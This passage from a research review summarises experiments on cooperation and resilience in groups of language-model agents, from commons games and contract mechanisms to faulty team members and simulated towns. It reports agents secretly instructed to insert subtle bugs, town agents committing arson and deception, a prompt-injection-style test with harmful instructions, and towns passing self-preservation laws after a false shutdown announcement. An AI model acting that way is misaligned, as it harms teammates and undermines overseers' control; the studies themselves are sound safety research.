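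Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour, or coordination. The best agents stood out from the baseline mainly for their persuasion, and the worst were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

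These labels can't isolate individual skills well, because there were only five settings. Persuasion applied to all of them except haggling, so a weakness in persuasion is hard to distinguish from haggling simply being easier. Only the reality show required following conventions, and only the pub scenario required coordination, so any other difficulty in those settings would look like a weakness in the corresponding skill.

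The logs show that agents also got distracted from their task, lost track of their goals or made selfish choices, and that the model sometimes produced text unrelated to the situation. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios. If so, the low scores reflect how the teams built their agents as well as the limits of the model.

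### Teams that compete

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) changed the social structure around a familiar game to test a theory about people. The theory is that repeated contact and competition between groups are together enough to sustain cooperation, but neither is enough alone.

Six agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with the moves labelled "action a" and "action b" to avoid loaded words. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Agents may leave a match early and move on to the next opponent. The first condition has no teams, and everyone plays everyone. In the second, there are two teams of three, and agents play only the other team. In the third, agents have teams but play everyone, including teammates.

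Tonini and Galke ran five tournaments per condition with each of three small reasoning models. The table shows the share of cooperative moves in all rounds and, after the slash, in the first rounds of matches, when agents didn't yet know whom they were facing:

| Model | No teams | Only rivals | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% / 27% | 23% / 26% | 32% / 39% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% / 29% | 13% / 29% | 43% / 43% |
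| Cogito 14B | 50% / 61% | 59% / 71% | 55% / 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third condition, and mainly with their own teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that an external enemy increased the pressure to cooperate within the team. Cogito didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because it understood the game less well. It gave the worst answers to questions about the rules and the state of play.

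A simpler explanation is that the prompt changed along with the teams. Agents without teams were instructed to get the highest personal score, agents that met only rivals to get the highest group score, and agents in the third condition to pursue both. Between teammates, the group score removes the Prisoner's Dilemma's incentive to defect. Two teammates earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that wants points for its team should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, even if there is no rival team.

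The overall rates fit this explanation. Of the 15 matches in the third condition, 6 are between teammates. An agent that cooperated with every teammate and no rival would cooperate in 40% of its matches, and Phi-4 cooperated in 43% of its moves. The higher cooperation in first rounds may have a similar explanation, since two of an agent's five potential opponents are teammates and it might cooperate in case it is facing one. Testing the effect of rivalry would require a condition in which agents play for their team's score but no other team exists.

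### Differences between the designs

The studies measure different things under the name of cooperation, and their prompts favour it to different degrees:

| Study | What counts as success | Partners | What the prompt or design encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | The resource lasts 12 months and yields a lot | The same four agents | High long-run income; one version also states the sustainable catch |
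| Faulkner and colleagues | The resource lasts six cycles and yields a lot | The same 7 or 19 agents | Some candidates have instructions to care about others |
| Vallinder and Hughes | High average wealth | A new partner every round | Individual wealth; the richest half survive |
| Smith and colleagues | A high share of the possible points | Unfamiliar characters and other entries | Developers knew that the contest rewarded cooperation |
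| Tonini and Galke | Many cooperative moves | Five agents, met in pairs | Personal score, team score or both |

The Donor Game is the hardest test of whether self-interested agents can develop cooperation, because agents are told only to seek individual wealth and the recipient of a gift can't give anything back to the donor. Success in GovSim requires less concern for others, because overfishing also hurts the agent that does it. The team tournament measures agents' moves but not their welfare, and its result depends on giving agents a goal that already includes their teammates' points.

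Apart from their assigned personalities, the agents in these groups are also much more alike than randomly chosen agents would be. In all five studies, the members of a group run on the same language model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study that uses GovSim, also uses one model per team, because differences in ability could themselves lead some agents to dominate or exploit others. Members of a GovSim group also have identical rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead lets one agent seize everything left in the shared pool.

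Using one model for every agent makes the results easier to interpret, but it may also make cooperation easier. Copies of a model are likely to reason similarly and settle on the same quota, and some models cooperate with partners whose choices they expect to match their own, as the previous section described. Vallinder and Hughes consider mixed populations far more likely in practice. GPT-4o became less cooperative when Li and Shirado grouped it with o1. Running GovSim with five agents from five developers would show whether a group can still agree on a limit when its members differ in foresight and generosity.

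## Which rules of interaction make agents cooperate?

In the previous section's studies, all members of a group ran on the same language model. Tewolde and colleagues had six different models play each other in every combination, and varied the rules of the game to see which led to cooperation. These are the CoopEval models that mostly defected in one-off games, and they were still told to maximise their own points.

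A cooperation mechanism is a rule of interaction that can make cooperation in selfish players' interest. CoopEval tests four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four still let players act as they would in the original game, and none adds points from outside.

### Four mechanisms in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The examples below use the payoffs from the first section. Two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

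Repetition lets the same players meet again and respond to what happened before. As explained in the section on one-off and repeated games, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. CoopEval uses 0.8, which means four more rounds on average, so a defector facing permanent punishment would gain 1 point immediately and then lose an expected 4. The models were shown only the last three rounds, but even with a three-round punishment, the expected loss would be 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, which is more than the defector gained.

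With reputation, players get a randomly chosen partner each round and can see what that partner did in the past. A defector may never meet the victim again, but later partners can refuse to cooperate. Buyers in online marketplaces similarly check a seller's ratings. As in the Donor Game, the problem is that a player who defected may only have been punishing a defector. One solution is to treat everyone as good at first and downgrade only players who defect against a good partner. Players then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. To apply this rule, they also need to know about their partner's earlier partners. CoopEval therefore has two versions of reputation, one that shows only the partner's own recent rounds and one that also traces the histories of earlier partners.

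With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. The mediator's plan is public. In the version that works, it cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
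| **A delegates** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A never earns less by delegating than by defecting, and earns more if B also delegates. This holds only because the mediator does not cooperate when just one player delegates. If it did, a player who expected the other to delegate could defect and get 3 instead of 2.

With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose that anyone who defects has to pay the other player 2 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

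| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 1 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now earns 1 point more by cooperating, whatever B does, so cooperation has replaced defection as the dominant action. The payment has to be more than 1 point, because at exactly 1 a player would earn the same either way. The contract only moves points between the players, so the total in each cell stays the same.

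### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then under each mechanism the players can reach the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by changing their own strategy at any point in the game, including points the players would reach only if someone deviated. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round, and for reputation it requires the version that includes earlier partners' histories.

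The experiments don't quite meet these conditions, because the models saw only three rounds of history. For histories that are limited but long enough, the paper proves a weaker result about ordinary Nash equilibria, in which players may rely on threats they wouldn't want to carry out.

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. A player loses points by cooperating if everyone else will defect in every round whatever happens, and signing a contract has no effect if nobody else signs. Once the contract in the example is in force, a selfish player has no reason to defect, so the risk is that players will fail to write a suitable contract, choose it or sign it.

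### The results depend on the game

The table shows rescaled welfare, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The averages are the published ones, and the columns for single games apply the same rescaling to the published payoffs:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
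| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best on average, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the three-player public goods game. Across the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77. In the Trust Game, repetition did better than both.

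The ranking nearly reverses in the Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as an additional check and left out of the averages. Full cooperation earns each player 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the two forms of reputation. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so players only need to be confident that their partner will do the same, and a record of past hunts can give them that confidence. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only about 3.5 points. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

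Contracts can also divide welfare unequally, which the average doesn't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned 1.78 points on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Claude's payoff varied widely between repeats, so one or two bad contracts may be responsible. Tewolde and colleagues also say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The instructions printed in the paper set no upper limit on payments, so a player could lose far more from a single badly chosen contract than from the game.

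### Why reputation did badly

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what each one changes. A contract states the new payments, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. A player who looks at a partner's record has to predict the partner's next move from it and then decide how to respond. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58% of it mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, more than under any other mechanism.

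The models other than Gemini also free-rode or undercut their partner 50 to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, when nobody had a record yet. Later partners saw these defections, and models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. A few early defectors can therefore lead many others to defect.

A good record didn't help much either. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Players therefore gain little by giving up a point to build a reputation. Tewolde also points out that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging records. A version that labelled players as good or bad by a fixed rule might work much better and would be easy to add.

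The evidence that additional history hurts is weaker. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of history length and chance of another round. The version with less information did better in three and worse in two. Most of the overall gap comes from the Trust Game.

They also report that reputation worked better with shorter histories and a lower chance of another round. The second finding is surprising, since a reputation should be worth less when the game is likely to end soon. Lowering the chance from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the average payoff in both versions, from 1.41 to 1.54 and from 1.36 to 1.47. But raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the payoff in one version and increased it in the other, so the overall pattern looks more like noise than a trend.

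### Writing and choosing the contracts

The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves. First, every agent in a game proposed one. A proposed contract specified, for each action, how many points a player who takes that action receives from the others or gives to them. The agents then voted and could approve as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and the program broke ties at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it, whereas each player could decide separately whether to delegate to a winning mediator.

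Many of the proposed contracts and mediators were good. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other action, whatever the others did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% did. The Trust Game was harder because its two players have different roles. There, 83% of Claude's contracts succeeded, compared with 50 to 67% of the other models'. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80 to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The mediators' success rate was about 22% lower in the other two games.

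Voting made up for some of the bad proposals. In most games, at least one proposal had everyone's approval 70 to 90% of the time, so a group needed only one member that could write a good contract, as long as the others recognised it. Players then signed the winning contract even more often. With mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues say this is why contracts did better in the mixed population.

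### Are the agents or the rules responsible?

The rules made a large difference. The same models with the same instruction went from 0.072 without a mechanism to 0.801 with contracts. The models hadn't become less selfish, since pursuing their own payoff was the most common reason they gave for their decisions under the mechanisms. Without the contracts, they would presumably go back to defecting.

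The agents mattered too, because they had to understand the rules to benefit from them. With mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.87 and GPT-4o scored 0.24. The theorem gives all four mechanisms much the same guarantee, so reputation must have done so much worse than contracts because of how the models dealt with each mechanism.

It's less clear that the agents had to be language models. A short program could propose a 2-point penalty for defection, approve and sign any contract that makes cooperation the dominant strategy, and then cooperate. Copies of this program would always cooperate fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues did not test such a program. They chose language models because the same agent can read and play under any rules that researchers describe in words, while older kinds of agents need a separate design for each mechanism. This flexibility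 is a real advantage, but it is separate from how well agents cooperate under a particular rule.

Researchers could separate the two contributions by giving every group a good contract and asking the players only to sign and play. If welfare rose from 0.801 to nearly 1, most of the shortfall would come from writing and choosing contracts. Researchers could also replace one player at a time with the simple program and see whether the group did better or worse.

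### When successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also ran their replicator dynamics simulation, in which users switch to models that earn more, with the mechanisms in place. Each of the six models starts with an equal share of the population, and its share then grows or shrinks over 1,000 steps depending on how its payoff compares with the others'. The table shows average welfare before and after:

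| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection works against cooperators, as the disappearance of GPT-4o showed. With a mechanism, models that cooperate successfully earn more, spread, and meet each other more often. The result for repetition is the most impressive, because it doesn't require a trusted mediator or anyone to enforce payments. (There are no figures for reputation. Its partners change every round, so the researchers couldn't build the table of results between models that the simulation requires.)

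A model's early success didn't always last. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common and the second-lowest at the end. It had apparently profited from partners that later died out.

No model changes its behaviour in this simulation; only the models' shares of the population change. The population can therefore score near 1 if the few surviving models cooperate well with each other, so the near-perfect scores don't show that a mixed population would learn to cooperate. The simulation also doesn't let new models enter. A developer who saw a population of reliable cooperators might build an agent to exploit them, and Tewolde lists this kind of robustness among the questions still under study. Users may also choose models for reasons other than payoffs in such games, such as price.

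### Limits of the comparison

The experiments include more than 50,000 decisions but only three repeats of each combination of mechanism, game and players, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on averages and warn against reading much into single combinations. The averages are enough to show that contracts did better than no mechanism, or that repetition did better than this form of reputation, but not to settle whether contracts are better than mediation.

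Tewolde stresses that CoopEval compares particular implementations, with only one or two versions of each mechanism. Another voting procedure might produce worse contracts, and a clearer reputation system might rank higher. The six models are also older or less capable than today's strongest. More capable models might write better contracts or read histories more accurately, but they might also find loopholes that these models missed.

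The games make contracts in particular easy to write and enforce. All the payoffs are small, known numbers, and the program monitors every action and transfers the points automatically, so nobody can hide a defection, dispute what happened or refuse to pay. Outside a game, two companies whose agents had agreed on a payment would need to establish who broke the agreement and then collect the money. A transfer also can't make up for some losses. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which may be worth much less to whoever receives it. Even where contracts work, the players could use them to collude against outsiders, which a later section discusses.

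### Cooperation based on similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested a fifth mechanism, which needs no future rounds, mediator or payments. They told each agent that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own. The agents played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs and still had to maximise their own points.

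A selfish agent might cooperate because of such a score if it treats the percentage as the chance that the other agent will make the same choice. If the score is 60% and the other agent defects in the remaining cases, cooperating earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 points on average, while defecting earns 1 point. Cooperating earns more whenever the score is above 50%. With these payoffs, that threshold holds as long as the other agent's behaviour in the remaining cases doesn't depend on one's own choice. Some models instead calculated as if the other agent would make the opposite choice in those cases, which raises the threshold to 75%.

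This kind of reasoning is disputed. Contracts don't depend on it, because they change the payoffs so that even a player who rejects the reasoning should cooperate.

Six of the nine models behaved roughly as the calculation predicts. They always defected at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80%. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, which lowers the theoretical threshold to 20%, the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at lower similarity scores. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even at 100%. Its reasoning was that two identical players would both see that defection is dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, and never at 100%. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random.

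The effect was weaker in the three-player public goods game. The theoretical threshold is also 50% in that game, but only Gemini 3 Flash, of the five models tested, cooperated at high rates. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma 4 31B cooperated only at 0% difference.

A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict how the other agent will act. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from a particular test, such as one on decision theory, moral dilemmas or everyday interests. The choice of test made little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider it. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score compared random die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to either agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma mostly ignored random scores, but still cooperated in about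 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Tewolde's summary that arbitrary scores work much like meaningful ones is accurate for two of the four models that responded to similarity at all.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers to test questions. On tests of personality traits and moral choices, the models agreed often enough to cooperate most of the time, and rescaled welfare was 0.71 and 0.73, respectively. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, their answers differed so much that they nearly always defected, and welfare was 0.02. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations from the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and welfare rose to 0.62. Their answers were no more alike than before, so the models cooperated more because they overestimated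 their similarity.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kundu and colleagues' best result with calculated similarity scores was 0.73, below CoopEval's results for repetition (0.77), mediation (0.83) and contracts (0.84). When the models judged similarity themselves, the best result was 0.80, between repetition and mediation. Kundu and colleagues rank the best calculated scores second among CoopEval's mechanisms, and the models' own judgements level with contracts. This ranking is too favourable because it compares results from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games, three of which are harder for most mechanisms or involve different roles. The two studies also used different models, so even the comparison within the Prisoner's Dilemma is rough.

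Agents that trust such scores are also easy to exploit. If Gemini 3 Flash met GPT-5.4 mini and both saw a score of 100%, Gemini would cooperate and get nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini would defect and get 3 points. Anyone able to forge a score could cause the same outcome, and Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that agents can't verify.

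## How well do groups of agents withstand shocks and faulty members?

The games in the previous section had fixed rules and no outside shocks. In practice, a group can lose some of its resources, take in a destructive newcomer or depend on a member that makes mistakes. Researchers have studied how LLM agents cope with such events in a virtual orchard, in teams working on a shared task and in simulated towns that run for weeks.

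### Two kinds of agent in an orchard

In 2024, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues first tested the resilience score described earlier by comparing two kinds of agent in the apple game Commons Harvest. One kind learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) over 1.28 million steps, with a reward for every apple eaten. The other kind ran on GPT-4 and had no training in the game. Software turned what each GPT-4 agent could see into a grid of characters and then into a written description. The GPT-4 agents also had a memory and planned before acting.

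In the first experiment, the program removed apples at one, two or three moments in a run. At each removal, every apple had a 30, 50 or 70% chance of disappearing, which gave nine scenarios. If no apples grew back, the mildest scenario, one removal at 30%, would leave 70% of them, and the harshest, three removals at 70%, would leave less than 3%. A tree dies only when it loses its last apple, and the program always left at least one per tree, so the removals alone couldn't kill a tree.

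The trained agents generally scored higher, and the GPT-4 groups' scores fell more steeply as the shocks became larger or more frequent. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to training. The reinforcement-learning agents had practised in episodes with few apples, while the GPT-4 agents seemed not to grasp how their picking would affect the supply. The GPT-4 agents picked quickly, and after the shocks all their trees eventually disappeared. The experiment therefore tests the effect of practice as much as the difference between the two technologies.

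Larger shocks didn't always lower the score. The trained agents did better after three removals at 30% than after two, and better after two removals at 50% than after two at 30%. The GPT-4 groups had the same score after two removals at 50% and two at 70%. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the first result to their score's bonus for groups that cope better with each successive shock. They suggest that the other two results come from the dynamics between agents and differences between scenarios. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the scores come from curves averaged over only five runs.

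The ranking reversed in the second experiment, in which two bots that picked apples without restraint entered the orchard for a while and then left. Scores were lower the longer the bots stayed, but the GPT-4 groups scored higher than the trained agents for all three lengths of stay. The trained agents carried on picking as before. In the GPT-4 groups, the number of apples moved back towards its normal course after the bots left, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents adapted to the bots.

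The apple count is weak evidence of adaptation, since it should improve anyway when two heavy eaters leave. Counting how many apples each remaining agent picked before, during and after the visit would be a better test. The study also measured each kind of agent against its own undisturbed runs, and the GPT-4 groups may have had lower scores to fall from.

### People and GPT-4 with a permanent intruder

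Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the orchard again in December 2025, with groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents. The orchard had six trees and room for 64 apples. This time, a bot that overharvested stayed for the whole run, and the groups also faced the nine combinations of removals. Half of the groups could communicate, with people sending voice messages of up to ten seconds and agents writing messages of up to 50 words.

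The human groups had high and stable scores in all nine scenarios, and talking improved them only slightly. The GPT-4 groups that couldn't talk did much worse as the removals became larger and more frequent. Those that could talk kept high scores in several of the intermediate scenarios and dropped sharply only when there were many severe removals. They still scored below the human groups.

Both populations ate at similar rates, and consumption was about equally fair in both. But people tended to leave the last apple on a tree, according to Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, whereas the agents tended to eat it. The program again spared trees with a single apple, so a tree disappeared only when an agent, a person or the bot took its last one. The removals made this mistake more likely by leaving many trees with only one or two apples. A group that never took the last apple would have lost trees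 only to the bot. Many of the GovSim groups described earlier failed in a similar way, because they didn't work out how their own harvest would affect the next month's stock.

The researchers then gave people a harder version, with runs of 1,000 steps instead of 250 and apples that grew back more slowly. On average, the orchard held about 25% of its maximum number of apples and 60% of its trees. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario. This version has no comparison with GPT-4 because GPT-4 groups had usually emptied the orchard before step 250.

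The content of the messages may explain why they helped the agents more. Both people and agents mostly used messages to share information about their surroundings. They rarely proposed a joint strategy or tried to reach an agreement. Each player could see only part of the orchard, so the agents may have gained mainly from pooling what they saw, and less from making commitments to each other.

The gap between people and agents could have causes other than skill at cooperation. People looked at a picture of the orchard, while GPT-4 worked from a written summary of a character grid, in which distances and positions are easy to lose. Giving people the same written summaries would show how much this matters. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses may apply to a broader class of LLM agents with similar planning and memory, but they tested only one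 model, and outcomes in GovSim ranged from collapse in the first month to survival for a year, depending on the model.

Another problem is that every group started with the mildest scenario and ended with the harshest. After each one, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and carried the lessons forward as memories. Their decline could be due to harsher shocks, a growing store of unhelpful memories, or both. Playing the scenarios in random order, with the memory erased in half of the runs, would separate the two causes.

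The human groups also had more apples and trees throughout, which raises their scores against the shared baseline described earlier, regardless of how well they recover. The study is good evidence that the people managed this orchard better than GPT-4 did, but it is less clear how much of their advantage is resilience in the narrower sense of recovering from a shock.

### One faulty member in a team

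Many LLM agents work in teams with a single goal, such as writing a program. The usual danger is that one member makes mistakes and the others build on them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how much damage one bad member does and whether the damage depends on how the team is organised.

They took six existing multi-agent systems and sorted them into three structures. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on four tasks: writing short Python programs, solving trick questions in arithmetic, translating ambiguous sentences, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The table shows how much performance fell on average when one agent was faulty:

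| Structure | How messages travel | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One way along a chain | An analyst briefs a coder, whose program goes to a tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Both ways between equals | One agent requests changes and another revises its answer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Both ways among some agents, with one above them | Two agents debate and a third judges | 5.5% |

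The researchers made agents faulty in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that it still did its job but added errors that the others would find hard to notice. In the second, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The second method is more predictable, because an agent instructed to make mistakes sometimes fails to. The other agents had no warning of the faults.

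The three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, which are inconsistent. The paper's abstract and results give a loss of 5.5% for the hierarchical structure, but its conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, and those two numbers can't average 5.5%.

Having several answers to compare, rather than hierarchy itself, may have protected the better teams. In a debate, the judge sees two answers to the same question and can choose the sound one, whereas in the linear teams only the faulty agent wrote code, so nobody had an alternative. Huang and colleagues themselves point out that the higher-level agent receives several versions. A flat team in which three agents solve the same problem and vote would have the same advantage. Comparing such a team with a debate under a judge would show whether hierarchy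 adds anything.

The mix of tasks may also have helped the hierarchical teams. Faulty agents reduced performance by 22.6% in programming, compared with 9.9% in arithmetic, 5.4% in judging answers and 4.7% in translation. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, but one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming. Programming may therefore count for more in the linear and flat figures, depending on how the researchers averaged the results.

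A hierarchy is also vulnerable to faults at the top. In the main experiments, the faulty member of a hierarchical team was a debater or a problem-solver, never the judge. In two of the other systems, Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent that assigns work did more damage than one that carries it out. One such team scored 22.0 in programming with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

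Even one faulty member can cancel the benefit of having a team. Without faults, the teams outscored a single agent by about 5 points out of 100. With a faulty member, they sometimes only matched the single agent or did worse.

### Errors that teams catch and errors they miss

The teams found obvious mistakes much more easily than plausible ones. Code that breaks the rules of the programming language looks unusual and won't run, whereas a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 looks normal but gives the wrong result. The plausible mistakes harmed the teams' performance more. When the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems improved, because the message was so bad that other agents asked for a correction.

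Sometimes a team did better with a faulty member than without one. In one programming task, an agent's code already contained a mistake, and the researchers inserted another next to it. A second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a revision, which fixed both. In debates, agents built on the same model tended to repeat themselves, and an obvious error could break the repetition. The largest improvement was 12.1%, by a debating team judging chatbot answers.

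Agents also trusted reassuring comments too readily. In one example, a program returned "false" where it should have returned "true". An agent noticed the bug when the code had no comments, but approved the code when a comment on the wrong line said the bug had been fixed. Huang and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six systems.

They tried two remedies. The "Challenger" adds a sentence or more to every agent's instructions, telling it that it may question what others send. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a three-agent linear team solved:

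| Fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Rewritten instructions lowered the team's score by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of them, or 96.4%. They recovered about 93% of the loss from inserted errors. The remedies barely reduced accuracy when no agent was faulty, although an Inspector that reads every message adds work. The remedies probably succeed because the other agents run on the same model as the coder and can often write the program themselves. These agents don't check the coder's work unless told to. A faulty Inspector would be a serious problem, since every message passes through it.

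Huang and colleagues measure resilience by how many problems a team solves, which differs from the resilience of a group's welfare. Their agents have no payoffs of their own, so a coder loses nothing by accepting a correction. In the orchard, an agent may knowingly eat the last apple and gain from it. An Inspector could point this out, but the agent would still have a reason to eat the apple. Preventing that requires changing the agent's goals or the rules, such as through the contracts in the previous section. A team that recovers well from bugs could therefore still fail to preserve a shared resource.

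### Virtual towns

Most of these experiments end within a few hundred steps. Emergence AI, an American company, has run much longer simulations in which agents live in a virtual town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of them. Each town has ten agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools for actions such as sending messages and setting buildings on fire. Agents need energy to stay alive. They can propose laws, which pass with 70% of the votes, and they can vote to remove a member permanently. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the program doesn't prevent them.

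Five towns ran for 15 days, differing only in the language model:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Theft, violence and arson | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily to the end | Moderate |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Many votes, little agreement |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | None |
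| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all within four days | Very frequent until the collapse | A few proposals |

Survival and public order didn't go together. All ten Gemini agents survived a run full of violence and arson, while the GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed each other but all died, apparently because they never organised themselves. The GPT-5-mini town would rank second if only crime were measured, and the Gemini town would tie with the Claude town on survival alone.

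The table shows one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. The first experiment shows which towns could keep themselves going under ordinary conditions, but it provides little evidence about resilience because the researchers didn't stage any shocks.

A later experiment included shocks. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Emergence AI ran eight towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each used a different model: GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The eighth mixed several models. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed town for 21. No town coped with every test. The Grok town died out on the fourth day, before any of the staged attacks, because all its agents ran out of energy.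 An earlier Grok model had failed just as fast in the first experiment, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the cause might be specific to this platform, such as how Grok handles its energy rules.

The first test was a series of deceptive messages meant to get agents to follow harmful instructions. In all seven remaining towns, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. But some kept engaging with the harmful material, and a few saved it in their long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to return to it about 46 hours after the attack ended. Warnings evidently weren't enough to protect the group, and memory, which is supposed to help agents learn from a shock, could also prolong its effects.

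In the second test, every agent saw a false announcement that people were planning a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. No town checked the claim before acting. The Gemini town passed a law to preserve its legacy within 78 minutes and later abolished its central bank. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to publish a correction. Many measures of resilience are based partly on speed of response, and the Gemini town would have looked good on that basis even though it was acting on a false claim.

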